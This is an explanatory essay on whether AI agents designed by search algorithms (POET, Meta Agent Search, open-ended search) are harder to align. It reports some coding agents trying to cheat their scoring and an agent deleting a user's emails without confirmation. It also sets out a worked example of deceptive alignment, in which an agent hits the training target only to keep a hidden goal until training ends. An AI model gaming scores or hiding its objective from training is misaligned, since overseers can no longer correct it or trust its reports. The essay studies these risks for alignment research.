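# Aligning AI agents designed by algorithms

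## How an algorithm comes to design an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as walking a robot across rough ground or fixing a fault in a large body of code. People design most agents by choosing the structure of the neural network, the rule by which it learns, the tasks it learns from and the software around it. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it does the tasks well. Some researchers instead automate part of the design with a *generating process*, a procedure that creates candidate agents, scores them and keeps some as material for the next candidates. A *generated agent* is one whose design, and not only its trained weights, came wholly or partly from such a process.

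Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what people intend. With a generated agent, people specify the conditions of a search and the search determines what the agent is like, so their intentions shape the agent indirectly. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Part of the disagreement depends on facts about how the generating processes work, which vary considerably between processes.

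### What people hand over

An algorithm sets the weights of nearly every modern learning system, but that alone doesn't make the system a generated agent. People can also let an algorithm choose the architecture, meaning which parts a neural network has and how they connect. In neural architecture search, a program proposes architectures, tests them and keeps the ones that perform best. Jeff Clune (2019) reported in *AI-GAs* that an architecture found this way held the best result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which human designers had already spent enormous effort.

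An algorithm can also design how an agent learns. Researchers call this meta-learning, and Clune sorts it into two families. In the first, the learning rule stays fixed, and an outer search looks for starting weights from which that rule can quickly learn any task in a given range. The rule is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error. In the second, the outer search trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, until the activity inside the network amounts to a learning procedure that no person wrote. The trained network can then learn new tasks without any change to its weights.

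An algorithm can also produce the environments in which agents train. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An algorithm can rewrite either part, but much of the work has moved to the scaffold since agents built on language models became common. Changes to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo, while updating the model's weights consolidates what the agent has gained. Ren and colleagues say this research picked up because foundation models can propose changes in ordinary language, whereas earlier systems had to search a vast space of tiny changes to raw weights or something close to assembly code.

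People can hand over more or less of an agent's design to an algorithm. In *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), a developer describes an agent in general terms, answers questions about safety limits and test suites, and confirms the specification. A "meta-agent", an agent that builds agents, then writes the configuration and prompts, runs the new agent on test tasks, and proposes fixes where it fails. The developer still decides what the agent is for. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could generate and modify its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. It lacked a reliable automatic way to judge what it produced.

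### Clune's proposal of 2019

Clune's paper gave this scattered work a common goal. He argued that most researchers were implicitly following a "manual" path to general AI, by which he meant roughly AI at least as smart as people. On that path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and later somebody has to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He thought people underrated the second job. The blocks combine in many ways, a block that works well with one may fail with another, and such a large machine would be very hard to debug.

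His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts simple and learns as much of the rest as possible. He gave two main reasons for thinking it could work. One was the history of computer vision. Researchers first programmed systems entirely by hand, then designed the visual features by hand and used learning to combine them, and from about 2012 had systems learn the features as well, with better results. The other was biological evolution, a simple procedure that produced the human mind, though it took more computation than anyone could reproduce.

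The proposal has three pillars: learned architectures, learned learning algorithms, and automatically generated training environments. The argument for the third is that a learner needs the right tasks in the right order, and nobody knows what those are. Clune considered this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

One way to generate environments is to fix a target, such as a particular robot skill, and produce whatever training material improves performance on it. Clune expected this to work for modest goals but fail for ambitious ones, because the score gives no guidance, or bad guidance, until the learner is already close. Selecting bacteria by their IQ-test results would never lead to intelligence, since every bacterium would score zero. Engineers rewarded for heating food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of radar. For ambitious goals he preferred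 *open-ended search*, which is meant to keep producing new things and has no fixed final target. In an AI-GA, this would mean an ever-growing set of environments and of agents that can cope with them, in the expectation that general intelligence would eventually emerge as the solution to one or more of the environments. People would not have to define intelligence in advance, but they would still have to decide what to reward the environment generator for, and Clune said he had no answer to that.

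All this predates the widespread use of agents built on language models and is best read as history. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that the generating path was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first, but expected hand-built systems to stay ahead in the near to medium term. Later work has combined the two paths, mostly by running searches on top of foundation models instead of from scratch.

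### POET: breeding obstacle courses and walkers together

Clune and his co-workers had already built a first attempt at the third pillar. It is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name. The setting is a flat, two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged walker with four motorised joints. A small neural network turns 24 readings, ten of them from range sensors, into commands for the joints. The walker has to cross a course that may contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, and a short list of numbers describes each course: how high the stumps are, how wide the gaps. At every time step the walker earns

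130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied)

unless it falls, which costs 100 points and ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

POET begins with one flat course and one walker whose weights are random. Its main loop then does three things over and over.

1. It breeds courses. Once a walker scores 200 or more on its own course, that course may have offspring, which are copies with some of the numbers changed at random. POET tries the current walkers on the new courses and discards any course that yields fewer than 50 points (too hard) or more than 300 (too easy). It favours courses unlike those it already has. When the list is full, the oldest courses drop out.
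2. It improves each walker on its own course by a method called evolution strategies. From the current weights θ it makes n slightly altered copies (512 in the experiments), scores each one, and shifts θ toward the alterations that did well. In symbols, the shift is α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random alteration, σ its scale, E the score and α the step size.
3. It attempts transfers. Walkers raised on other courses get a try at each course, and if one of them beats the resident walker, a copy of it takes over.

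The transfers matter because a walker can get stuck with a clumsy gait that its own course rewards and that small changes cannot improve. A walker from a different course may have learned a better one.

To see whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues took hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser. They ran five attempts per course, each up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a dangerous obstacle, which earns a few points and avoids the penalty for falling. The comparison somewhat favours POET, because its own route had led to the test courses. But a simpler curriculum that built up directly toward the hard courses also failed on many of them.

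People fixed the walker's body, its sensors, the layout of its network and the reward formula, while POET chose the sequence of courses and therefore which skills a walker had occasion to learn. The walkers are thus only marginal examples of generated agents, and the range of what could emerge was narrow. Clune pointed out that no run of POET could produce a door or a game of chess, because the list of numbers describing a course cannot represent them. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), conceded that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation, an old difficulty in the field.

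### Meta Agent Search: a language model that writes agents

Five years after the AI-GA proposal, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) handed far more of an agent's design to a generating process. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* treats the design of an agent as a search with three parts: a search space (which agents the process can express), a search algorithm (how it moves through that space) and an evaluation function (how it scores a candidate). Earlier systems mostly searched over prompts, so they could reword an agent's instructions but not change the order in which it did things. Hu and colleagues let the process write agents as Python code, which in principle covers any agent a programmer could write.

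Meta Agent Search, the algorithm by Hu and colleagues, uses one language model as the designer. The designer writes each new agent as a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. It works within a framework of under 100 lines, which provides basic functions such as sending a query to a model. The process keeps an *archive* of earlier agents and their scores, which Hu and colleagues usually seeded with published designs. In each round, the designer receives the archive, describes a new idea in words, writes it as code and reviews its draft twice for novelty. The process then runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer may revise it up to five times. The process then adds the agent and its score to the archive. The designer is instructed to make agents that are interestingly new as well as good, as in open-ended search.

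In a run on small puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, later designs built on earlier ones. The third round produced an agent that drafted several answers, refined them and combined the best. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 added different kinds of feedback on the drafts, and the best agent of the run combined all of those. On other benchmarks, the generated agents beat the strongest published designs by 79.4 to 65.8 in reading comprehension and by 53.4 to 39.0 in mathematics, both out of 100. In science the gap was small, 34.6 to 31.6. GPT-4 designed the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them, so the absolute scores don't reflect what current models can do.

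A later re-test casts doubt on the value of the archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared three versions of the search on the same four benchmarks. In the first, the designer saw every earlier agent, as in Hu and colleagues' work. In the second, it saw only the seven starting designs, so it could not learn from its own designs. In the third, it saw the seven best agents so far. On held-out questions, the best agents from these searches averaged 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2 respectively, against 49.0 for the best starting design. The full archive therefore did worse than no memory, though this result averages only three runs and most of the gap comes from the mathematics benchmark. El and colleagues also did not test ARC, so the accumulation of ideas that Hu and colleagues observed there may have been real. Automated design helped in both studies,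 but the evidence that it helped by accumulating discoveries is weaker than the first paper suggests. The search repaid its cost on only two of the four benchmarks, and only after about 15,000 questions.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Researchers have meanwhile turned to agents that modify themselves. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys half a dozen of these, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which combines rewriting its own code with an evolving population. *Hyperagents* (2026) merges the agent that does the task and the agent that designs agents into one editable program.

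General-purpose coding agents have had limited success at designing other agents. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave them 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for mathematics, science questions, programming contests, software repair or work in a computer terminal. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and task beat the average of the human-built baseline. Results also varied widely between runs of the same combination. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 built software-repair agents that solved 60%, 51% and 22% of the problems in its three runs. A few of the coding agents tried to cheat the scoring, but failed. The best agents they built were simple, and often did little more than make many attempts in parallel and take a majority vote.

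Lu and colleagues tested models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so their results may not hold for the stronger models released since. They also studied only a single working session by one coding agent, so we can infer little from their results about a process that maintains a population for weeks.

### From what people want to what the agent pursues

Aligning any of these systems begins with *value specification*, which means stating what an AI system should pursue so that what it does pursue matches what people intend. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which a generating process can be said to aim at something. The *ideal objective* is what the people running the process want from it, including safety, even when nobody mentions it. The *explicit incentives* are the scores and selection rules that drive the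 search. The *agent incentives* are what the finished agent ends up pursuing, if it can itself learn.

A company might set up a generating process to design a robot vacuum cleaner. The company's ideal objective is clean floors, with the vases still standing. For the explicit incentive, it picks something a computer can measure, which is how much dirt a design collects in an hour in a set of test flats. The process keeps the designs that collect the most. The winning design goes on learning in the customer's home, so it needs an internal signal of how well it is doing. Perhaps that signal is the rattle of grit in the intake, because rattle and dirt always went together in the test flats. The agent incentive is then to seek out the rattle, which the company never planned.

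The levels can fail to match in two places. The first is between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, a vacuum might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt again and again. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what people meant the measure to capture. A better measure, such as how clean the floor is afterwards, would remove the fault. The second is between the explicit incentives and the agent incentive. In a house with a gravel path outside the door, the rattle-seeking vacuum may leave the floor dirty and head for the gravel. This can happen even if the measure was good in the test flats, because the agent incentive matched the measure there but no longer matches it in the new house.

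The walkers that froze in front of obstacles, which Wang and colleagues had trained directly on the hard courses without POET, fit neither case. They scored at most 40 points, where 230 counted as success, so they had not hacked the score. The optimiser had failed to find the behaviour that would have scored well.

In Meta Agent Search, the first two levels clearly differ. Hu and colleagues note that an evaluation function could include cost or safety, but theirs measured only performance. Safety was part of their ideal objective, but they handled it outside the search, by running the generated code in isolated containers and inspecting it by hand, so it did not affect which agents the search kept.

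According to Ecoffet and colleagues, explicit incentives in ordinary directed search nearly always translate the ideal objective directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentives are closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. For example, POET requires a new course to yield between 50 and 300 points. This rule doesn't describe any skill that anyone wanted a walker to have, but Wang and colleagues adopted it because they expected skills to follow.

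## The case that generated agents are harder to align

Worries about leaving the design of an AI to a search are older than POET or Meta Agent Search. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) considers evolution as a possible answer to what he calls the value-loading problem, how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He thinks writing the goals by hand is hopeless for any rich human value. A programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness ultimately in terms of arithmetic operations and memory addresses. People overlook how complicated their values are, much as they overlook the work their brains do to find a jar in the kitchen.

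In Bostrom's description, an evolutionary algorithm alternates between adding randomly varied candidates and discarding those that score badly on a test. A powerful search may find a candidate that satisfies the test's written criterion but not the unwritten expectations of the people who wrote it. This risk applies even if they want a mind with ordinary human values, which evolution has already produced once, and it also applies if they want a perfectly obedient one. A criterion that captured everything they cared about would remove the risk, but anyone who could write it would already have solved the value-loading problem.

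He also has a moral objection. Biological evolution works through enormous suffering, and a process that imitated it closely enough to produce human-like minds might inflict similar suffering on the minds it tried out. Later in the chapter, in a box of ideas he calls half-baked, he suggests trusting AIs more if their makers did not rely heavily on evolutionary algorithms.

Bostrom's circularity argument applies to many kinds of powerful search, as he acknowledges. Ordinary training of a human-designed network is also a search guided by a written criterion. So the argument shows that generating agents with an algorithm doesn't solve value specification, but it doesn't show that doing so makes the problem worse.

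*Superintelligence 20*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of value loading. Davis argues that an AI able to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he sees no technical obstacle to getting it to follow the morality it understands. He would choose a group of admirable dead people and instruct the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom had already replied in the book that an AI could know exactly what people meant and still be indifferent to it. Generated agents add a further complication, because Davis's proposal needs an agent that acts on instructions. Agents built on language models mostly do, but an agent that a search built up from random weights might not, unless following instructions had raised its score during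 the search.

### What people give up by not building the agent

Clune wants researchers to pursue AI-generating algorithms, yet he thinks this approach is more dangerous than building AI by hand. People have less control over a search than over a machine they assemble piece by piece, so he considers a generated AI less likely to share human values. AI systems already routinely find strategies that surprise researchers, and he expects more of these surprises as generating processes make larger advances without human help.

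He is particularly concerned about searches that copy the competitiveness of nature. A researcher might try to speed up progress by making agents fight for survival in a simulated world. This could produce an AI with human vices such as violence, jealousy and deception because those traits helped agents survive there, even if the researcher never intended it. For example, a rule that gives agents points for holding territory also rewards them for deceiving a neighbour whenever that gains them territory.

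Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, do not find this compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Their objection applies less to Clune's version, which concerns worlds that someone has deliberately made competitive, but that version also covers fewer systems. POET's walkers compete only through their scores on an obstacle course, and the agents in Meta Agent Search answer test questions without interacting.

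Competition between developers could make matters worse. If harsh simulated worlds led to general AI faster, or if people merely believed they did, some organisations would have an incentive to use them despite the risk. Clune presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that harsher worlds would lead to general AI faster.

Generated agents may also be harder to understand. People who build a system module by module learn something about what each module does and why, whereas a search may produce one very large black box. Clune doubts how much this matters, because people already understand very little of what happens inside ordinary neural networks. Once those networks are large enough, the added difficulty of understanding a generated one may not matter in practice. But he stresses that for safety, researchers need to understand a generated system around the time it becomes powerful,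 and they might only manage it after years of study.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the extra obscurity could matter because methods for interpreting neural networks often depend on manual analysis and suit particular architectures. If a search invented a new architecture, researchers might have to start again, and neuroscience shows how long it can take to reverse-engineer a brain that nobody designed. This concern applies only where the search invents an architecture. Meta Agent Search writes readable programs, but a person can follow every line of one without knowing how the language model it calls will respond. Readable code therefore makes it easy for people to conclude too early that they understand the system, a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) called the greatest danger of AI in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

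Clune's largest concern is that an AI-GA is, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. Progress might also come suddenly, if someone combined the right ingredients with an amount of computation that had previously achieved little, and only afterwards discovered what they had started. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress beforehand, but he considered it much more conceivable than in conventional research. He argued that no amount of computation would make a system trained to recognise images, play Go or generate text suddenly become sentient. This comparison conflates sentience with intelligence, and it is now less convincing about intelligence, since models trained to generate text are the basis for fairly general agents. If conventional training can also produce unexpected abilities, a sudden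 jump is less distinctive of generating processes than Clune supposed.

### The argument from indirectness

The clearest argument that generated agents pose a distinct difficulty is about how far people's decisions are from the resulting agent. In any system that learns its own goals, people's intentions are translated twice, first into explicit incentives and then into agent incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues think this indirectness is harder to control in open-ended search, where the explicit incentives are only a guess.

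Someone training a classifier to be accurate can find some of the faults in the measure before training starts by asking whether they would be happy with a classifier that scored perfectly. This question doesn't help someone who hopes to produce general intelligence by rewarding simulated organisms for surviving and reproducing, because bacteria do both superbly without general intelligence. The incentive is useful only if the search takes a particular route, and nobody can work out that route from the incentive.

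Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the person running an open-ended search to someone who regulates an economy, allocates research funds or designs a multiplayer online game. A regulator can change the rules firms compete under but doesn't design their products. Errors are also harder to correct in an open-ended search. If the robot vacuum hacks its reward, the company can change the measure and retrain it. But a new rule in an open-ended search alters which environments appear, which agents do well in them and which of those become parents, so its main effects may come many rounds later.

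Such interventions have gone wrong in biology. People trying to increase honey production created "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged its ecology without solving the problem they were meant to solve. But breeders turned wolves into dogs, and researchers bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues take the dogs and foxes as evidence that people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Those breeders selected directly for the trait they wanted, however, which is much closer to directed search. The bees and toads are a better analogy for setting conditions and waiting, although nobody can pause or rerun an ecosystem as they can a computer simulation.

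How much indirectness matters depends on how predictable these searches are. If different runs tend to arrive at similar agents, people can learn from early runs which incentives work, but they have little hope of steering the search through incentives if small changes in the starting conditions lead to completely different agents. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing this by running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. They leave the result open and claim only that safety *may* be harder to achieve in open-ended search.

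### Agents that search for themselves

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides a more precise vocabulary for the second translation, from explicit incentives to agent incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues partly adapted this vocabulary. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A program that plans a route by comparing possible paths is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

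Training can therefore involve two optimizers. The *base optimizer* is the procedure, usually gradient descent, that selects the system according to a *base objective*. If the selected system is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective that guides its search is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, but they don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

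The base objective is an explicit incentive, and a mesa-objective is one form an agent incentive can take. The definition of a mesa-objective excludes agents that run entirely on tuned habits, however purposeful their behaviour looks. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between what people intend and the base objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Some generating processes design a learning rule, which then trains the agent. This creates a third level of optimization and another place where the objective can change. Hubinger and colleagues mention such higher-level optimizers but don't analyse them.

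Would a generating process be especially likely to produce mesa-optimizers? A small model in the paper suggests that variety in the environment matters. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which requires completely different behaviour. The base optimizer has a budget P of optimization power, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of candidates still under consideration. It can use the budget to tune the agent's behaviour directly, but it then has to divide it among the N versions. Or it can spend part of it, f(x), on finding an agent that does x bits of searching for itself in whichever version it meets. The best amount of internal search is

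x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 2 versions of the environment, the best x is 1, so the agent does almost no searching. With 100 versions, the best x is 50. Tuning then contributes 75 bits per version and the agent's own search contributes 50, for a total of 125, compared with 100 from tuning alone. With 200 versions, the best x is 100, which uses the entire budget and gives 100 bits per version, compared with 50 from tuning alone.

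Open-ended search is designed to increase N. POET, for example, favours unfamiliar courses. So if the model is right, a search that produces great variety will also tend to favour agents with objectives of their own. Hubinger and colleagues identify two further conditions that apply to generating processes. The first is memory, which lets an agent carry out longer computations and which many modern scaffolds provide. The second is pressure to keep designs compact, which arises in architecture search when a process must learn a single policy for designing architectures across many problems. That pressure favours general search procedures, which are a compact way to produce complicated behaviour.

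This argument is still theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable assumptions, and they deliberately gave no examples of trained mesa-optimizers, partly because researchers would find it hard to recognise one inside a neural network. Some generated agents do search, including the best one from Hu and colleagues' run on the ARC puzzles, which chose among its own drafts. But a person could inspect the code and prompts that agent used to search, and the concern is mainly about objectives that nobody can read.

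### A thousand mazes with green exits

A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective without lowering the agent's score. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. Suppose, similarly, that a generating process tests agents in 1,000 mazes and awards one point for each maze in which the agent reaches the exit. In every maze, the exit is the only green thing. One candidate looks for exits and another looks for green things, so both score 1,000. Because the process selects agents only by score, it can't distinguish between the two, even if it repeats the same mazes.

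If every exit is then painted blue and a green crate is placed in a dead end, the exit-seeker still scores 1,000. The green-seeker reaches the crate each time, as skilfully as it used to find the exit, and scores 0. Hubinger and colleagues would call the exit-seeker *robustly aligned*, because its objective still agrees with the base objective in new conditions, and the green-seeker *pseudo-aligned*, because the two objectives agreed only in training.

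A few varied mazes might not be enough to fix this. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 training mazes had blue exits and green crates. The exit-seeker would score 1,000 over the full set and the green-seeker 990. If the process tested both candidates on the same random sample of 50 mazes to save time, the sample would contain none of those 10 about 60% of the time, and the two would tie. Over many rounds, the exit-seeker should still come out ahead if nothing else favours the green-seeker.

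Hubinger and colleagues expect that a search for agents will often produce one that pursues something other than the intended objective. If every exit in the training mazes is green, for example, an agent may learn to seek green things instead of exits, because it can see green directly but has to know something about mazes to recognise an exit. Searches tend to favour simple solutions, and usually more of the simple objectives fit only the training data than match the intended objective everywhere. One remedy is to train the agent on situations that are chosen so that each simpler rival objective fails in at least one of them. If the length of an objective in bits measures how hard it is for the search to find, a 10-bit objective has up to 1,023 shorter rivals and a 20-bit objective has up to about a million. Human values would presumably take far more than 20 bits to describe.

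People who train a single network by hand can make the same mistake, and experimenters have produced agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in this way. The argument that generated agents are harder to align is that no person chooses their training environments. Someone who painted every maze exit green may eventually remember doing it, but when an algorithm generates the mazes, nobody has made that choice, and a misleading regularity may be one that no person would think to check for. Some regularities also come from how the algorithm describes its environments. Every POET course has its finish in the forward direction, because the numbers that describe a course can't represent a finish anywhere else. If a walker could have goals, no number of POET courses would distinguish the goal of finishing from the goal of moving forward.

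An environment generator could make many more mazes than a person would draw by hand, and vary them. This would help with alignment if the mazes varied in the features that distinguish the intended objective from other objectives the agent might learn instead. But generating mazes only for novelty doesn't specifically favor those features.

### Agents that behave well only while selection lasts

More training can correct the green-seeker's objective so that it matches the exit-seeker's. But if an agent is capable enough, more training could instead teach it what the test rewards and leave its objective unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*, where the agent performs well on the base objective because doing so protects its own, different objective.

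One example is an agent on a three-by-three grid that makes five attempts. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible across all five attempts. If it goes to B on either of the first two attempts, training will turn it into an A-seeker. Training then ends, and nothing can change its objective during the last three attempts. If the agent goes to B immediately, it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times. An agent that knows this can therefore achieve more of its own objective by going to A until training ends.

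Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The agent must know that a process is selecting it for something and have some idea what that is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end.

Their analysis mostly assumes that training repeatedly adjusts one agent. They set aside processes that create a new agent at each step, which is roughly how Meta Agent Search works. In that setting, an agent risks being passed over rather than modified. The logic could still apply to an agent whose goals extend past its evaluation, because it needs a good score to be chosen. Running the search with no planned end offers little protection, because selection still ends for any copy that people deploy.

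The second condition may be easier to meet now than it was in 2019. The training data of language models contain many descriptions of how people build and test AI agents, and an agent built on such a model could use that information. POET's walkers, by contrast, have no way to learn that a selection process exists. Even if the condition is easier to meet, that is not evidence that generating processes produce deceptive agents, and Hubinger and colleagues present deceptive alignment as hypothetical.

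### When there is no fixed objective to match

The maze example depends on a known base objective, which is to reach the exit. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems lack a known base objective. They define an open-ended system as one that continually produces artifacts, such as agents, programs or discoveries, that are both novel and learnable to an observer.

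Let Aₜ be the artifact produced at time t, and let Mₜ be the observer's ability to predict, based on everything the system has produced up to then. The loss L(Mₜ, A) measures how badly that observer predicts an artifact A. The system is novel if

∀ t < t′ ∃ t\* > t′ : E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ\*)].

If the observer stops learning at time t, then for any later artifact there will be an even later one that the observer is expected to predict worse. Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is built into open-endedness. People cannot tell from what the system has produced so far whether everything it produces later will be safe. Conventional reinforcement learning trains an agent with a fixed reward, which at least gives observers a reason to expect high-reward behaviour more often than low-reward behaviour.

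The conclusion follows from the definition, but it is weaker than it may sound. The definition only requires the loss to keep rising, and it could rise from 0.10 towards 0.20 forever without reaching 0.20. The artifacts would keep getting slightly less predictable, but the observer would still predict all of them fairly well. Unpredictable artifacts also need not be dangerous, since a system that wrote a surprising new poem every day could meet the definition.

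Sheth and colleagues also restate the result in terms of probability, claiming that the observer will on average have given later artifacts lower probability. This doesn't strictly follow from the result about loss. Suppose the observer always gave the earlier artifact a probability of 0.3, and gave the later one 0.9 half the time and 0.05 the other half. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the later artifact has a higher average loss (1.55 against 1.20) but also a higher average probability (0.475 against 0.3). This objection is technical and doesn't affect the claim about loss.

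The requirement of learnability matters more. It says that an observer who has seen more of the system's history must predict later artifacts better than one who stopped earlier:

∀ t < t′ < t\* : E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ\*)] > E[L(Mₜ′, Aₜ\*)].

The same definition implies both that artifacts are hard to predict in advance and that continued observation helps. The argument therefore counts mainly against approving a system once and leaving it to run. Accordingly, Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something to check repeatedly.

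Sheth and colleagues' real-world evidence is weaker than their theoretical argument. They cite an agent running on the OpenClaw software that began deleting a user's emails. It had been told to ask for confirmation before acting, but the software dropped that instruction when it compressed the agent's working memory, and the user couldn't stop the agent remotely. This was a serious failure of a long-running agent, but it involved no search for new agents and no pressure towards novelty, so we can learn little from it about open-endedness itself. Sheth and colleagues call cases like this precursors and acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

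Misalignment is usually explained by comparing a system with an objective that people specified, and asking whether the objective was wrong or the system learned something else. Sheth and colleagues say that open-ended systems, whether or not they are predictable, have no fixed objective to compare them with. Values enter through the whole process, including its selection rules, its environments and the interactions between its parts, and they can change as the process continues. Even components that are each well aligned may interact in harmful ways.

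The phrase "no fixed objective" is an overstatement if taken literally as a description of existing systems. POET and Meta Agent Search both have explicit incentives, and researchers can check what those incentives favour.

The argument is stronger if it is about the purpose of those incentives. An agent that fully adopted a well-chosen objective would be a success in directed search, but in open-ended search, matching the incentive may not be desirable at all. For example, POET requires a new course to yield between 50 and 300 points. A walker that adopted this rule as its goal would try to score within that range on every course, so it would be no use to anyone who wanted a good walker.

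## The case that they pose the ordinary alignment problem

A sceptic can accept the examples of the vacuum cleaner and the mazes and still deny that generated agents are special, because nobody writes the goals of an ordinary neural network by hand either. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), contrasts language models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but they can't predict exactly what will emerge, just as a gardener can't predict the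 exact shape of a plant.

Amodei thinks this kind of training could by itself make a model able to deceive people and inclined to seek power. Clune feared much the same traits would come from simulated worlds in which agents fight to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also hold that general-purpose AI systems are "grown, not crafted", as Lawfare reports, and they conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. That conclusion is highly contested, but the argument for it doesn't involve a generating process. If they are right, ordinary training is enough for people to lose control of what a system pursues.

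On this view, designed and generated agents differ only in degree. The conditions that Amodei lists correspond roughly to Clune's three pillars, and POET automated only one of these, the training environments. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems raise a distinct problem, but they also place existing agents on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended systems, and they expect some of the same risks to appear in weaker form along it. Clune grants that large networks may become so opaque that the extra opacity of a generated one hardly matters.

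A difference of degree can still be large. In Amodei's analogy, the choice of species strongly constrains what grows. Most developers of language models have chosen the same species, an architecture called the transformer, so researchers can apply much of what they learn from one model to the next. A search that invented its own architectures would remove that advantage.

### Tools made for known architectures

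The main reply to the argument from opacity is to develop *automatic* interpretability, meaning methods that could make sense of an unfamiliar architecture without years of human effort. Ecoffet and colleagues call for this because existing methods, such as tracing a decision to particular neurons or finding the inputs that make a neuron respond, are tied to known architectures. They admit that the problem is too ill-defined to turn easily into a machine-learning task. As a first step, they suggest testing existing methods on the agents that current open-ended searches produce.

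Amodei's history of the field suggests how long researchers might take to understand a new architecture. Between 2014 and 2020, they worked mainly on vision models. They could identify single neurons that responded to cars or wheels and show how the car detector used the wheel detectors. When his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they had to develop new mathematics and software. They soon found that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, eventually let them find combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, called features. By Amodei's account, researchers could not identify millions of features until about 2024. The move to a new kind of network therefore took roughly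 three years, although it also involved a change from images to text. People had also designed the new networks and could explain what each part was for, which might not be true of an architecture found by a search.

Automation has helped since then. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to work out what they meant. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. Knowing the features doesn't explain how a model uses them, so researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In 2025, researchers were still finding circuits by hand, and had found only a small number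 of the millions Amodei expected.

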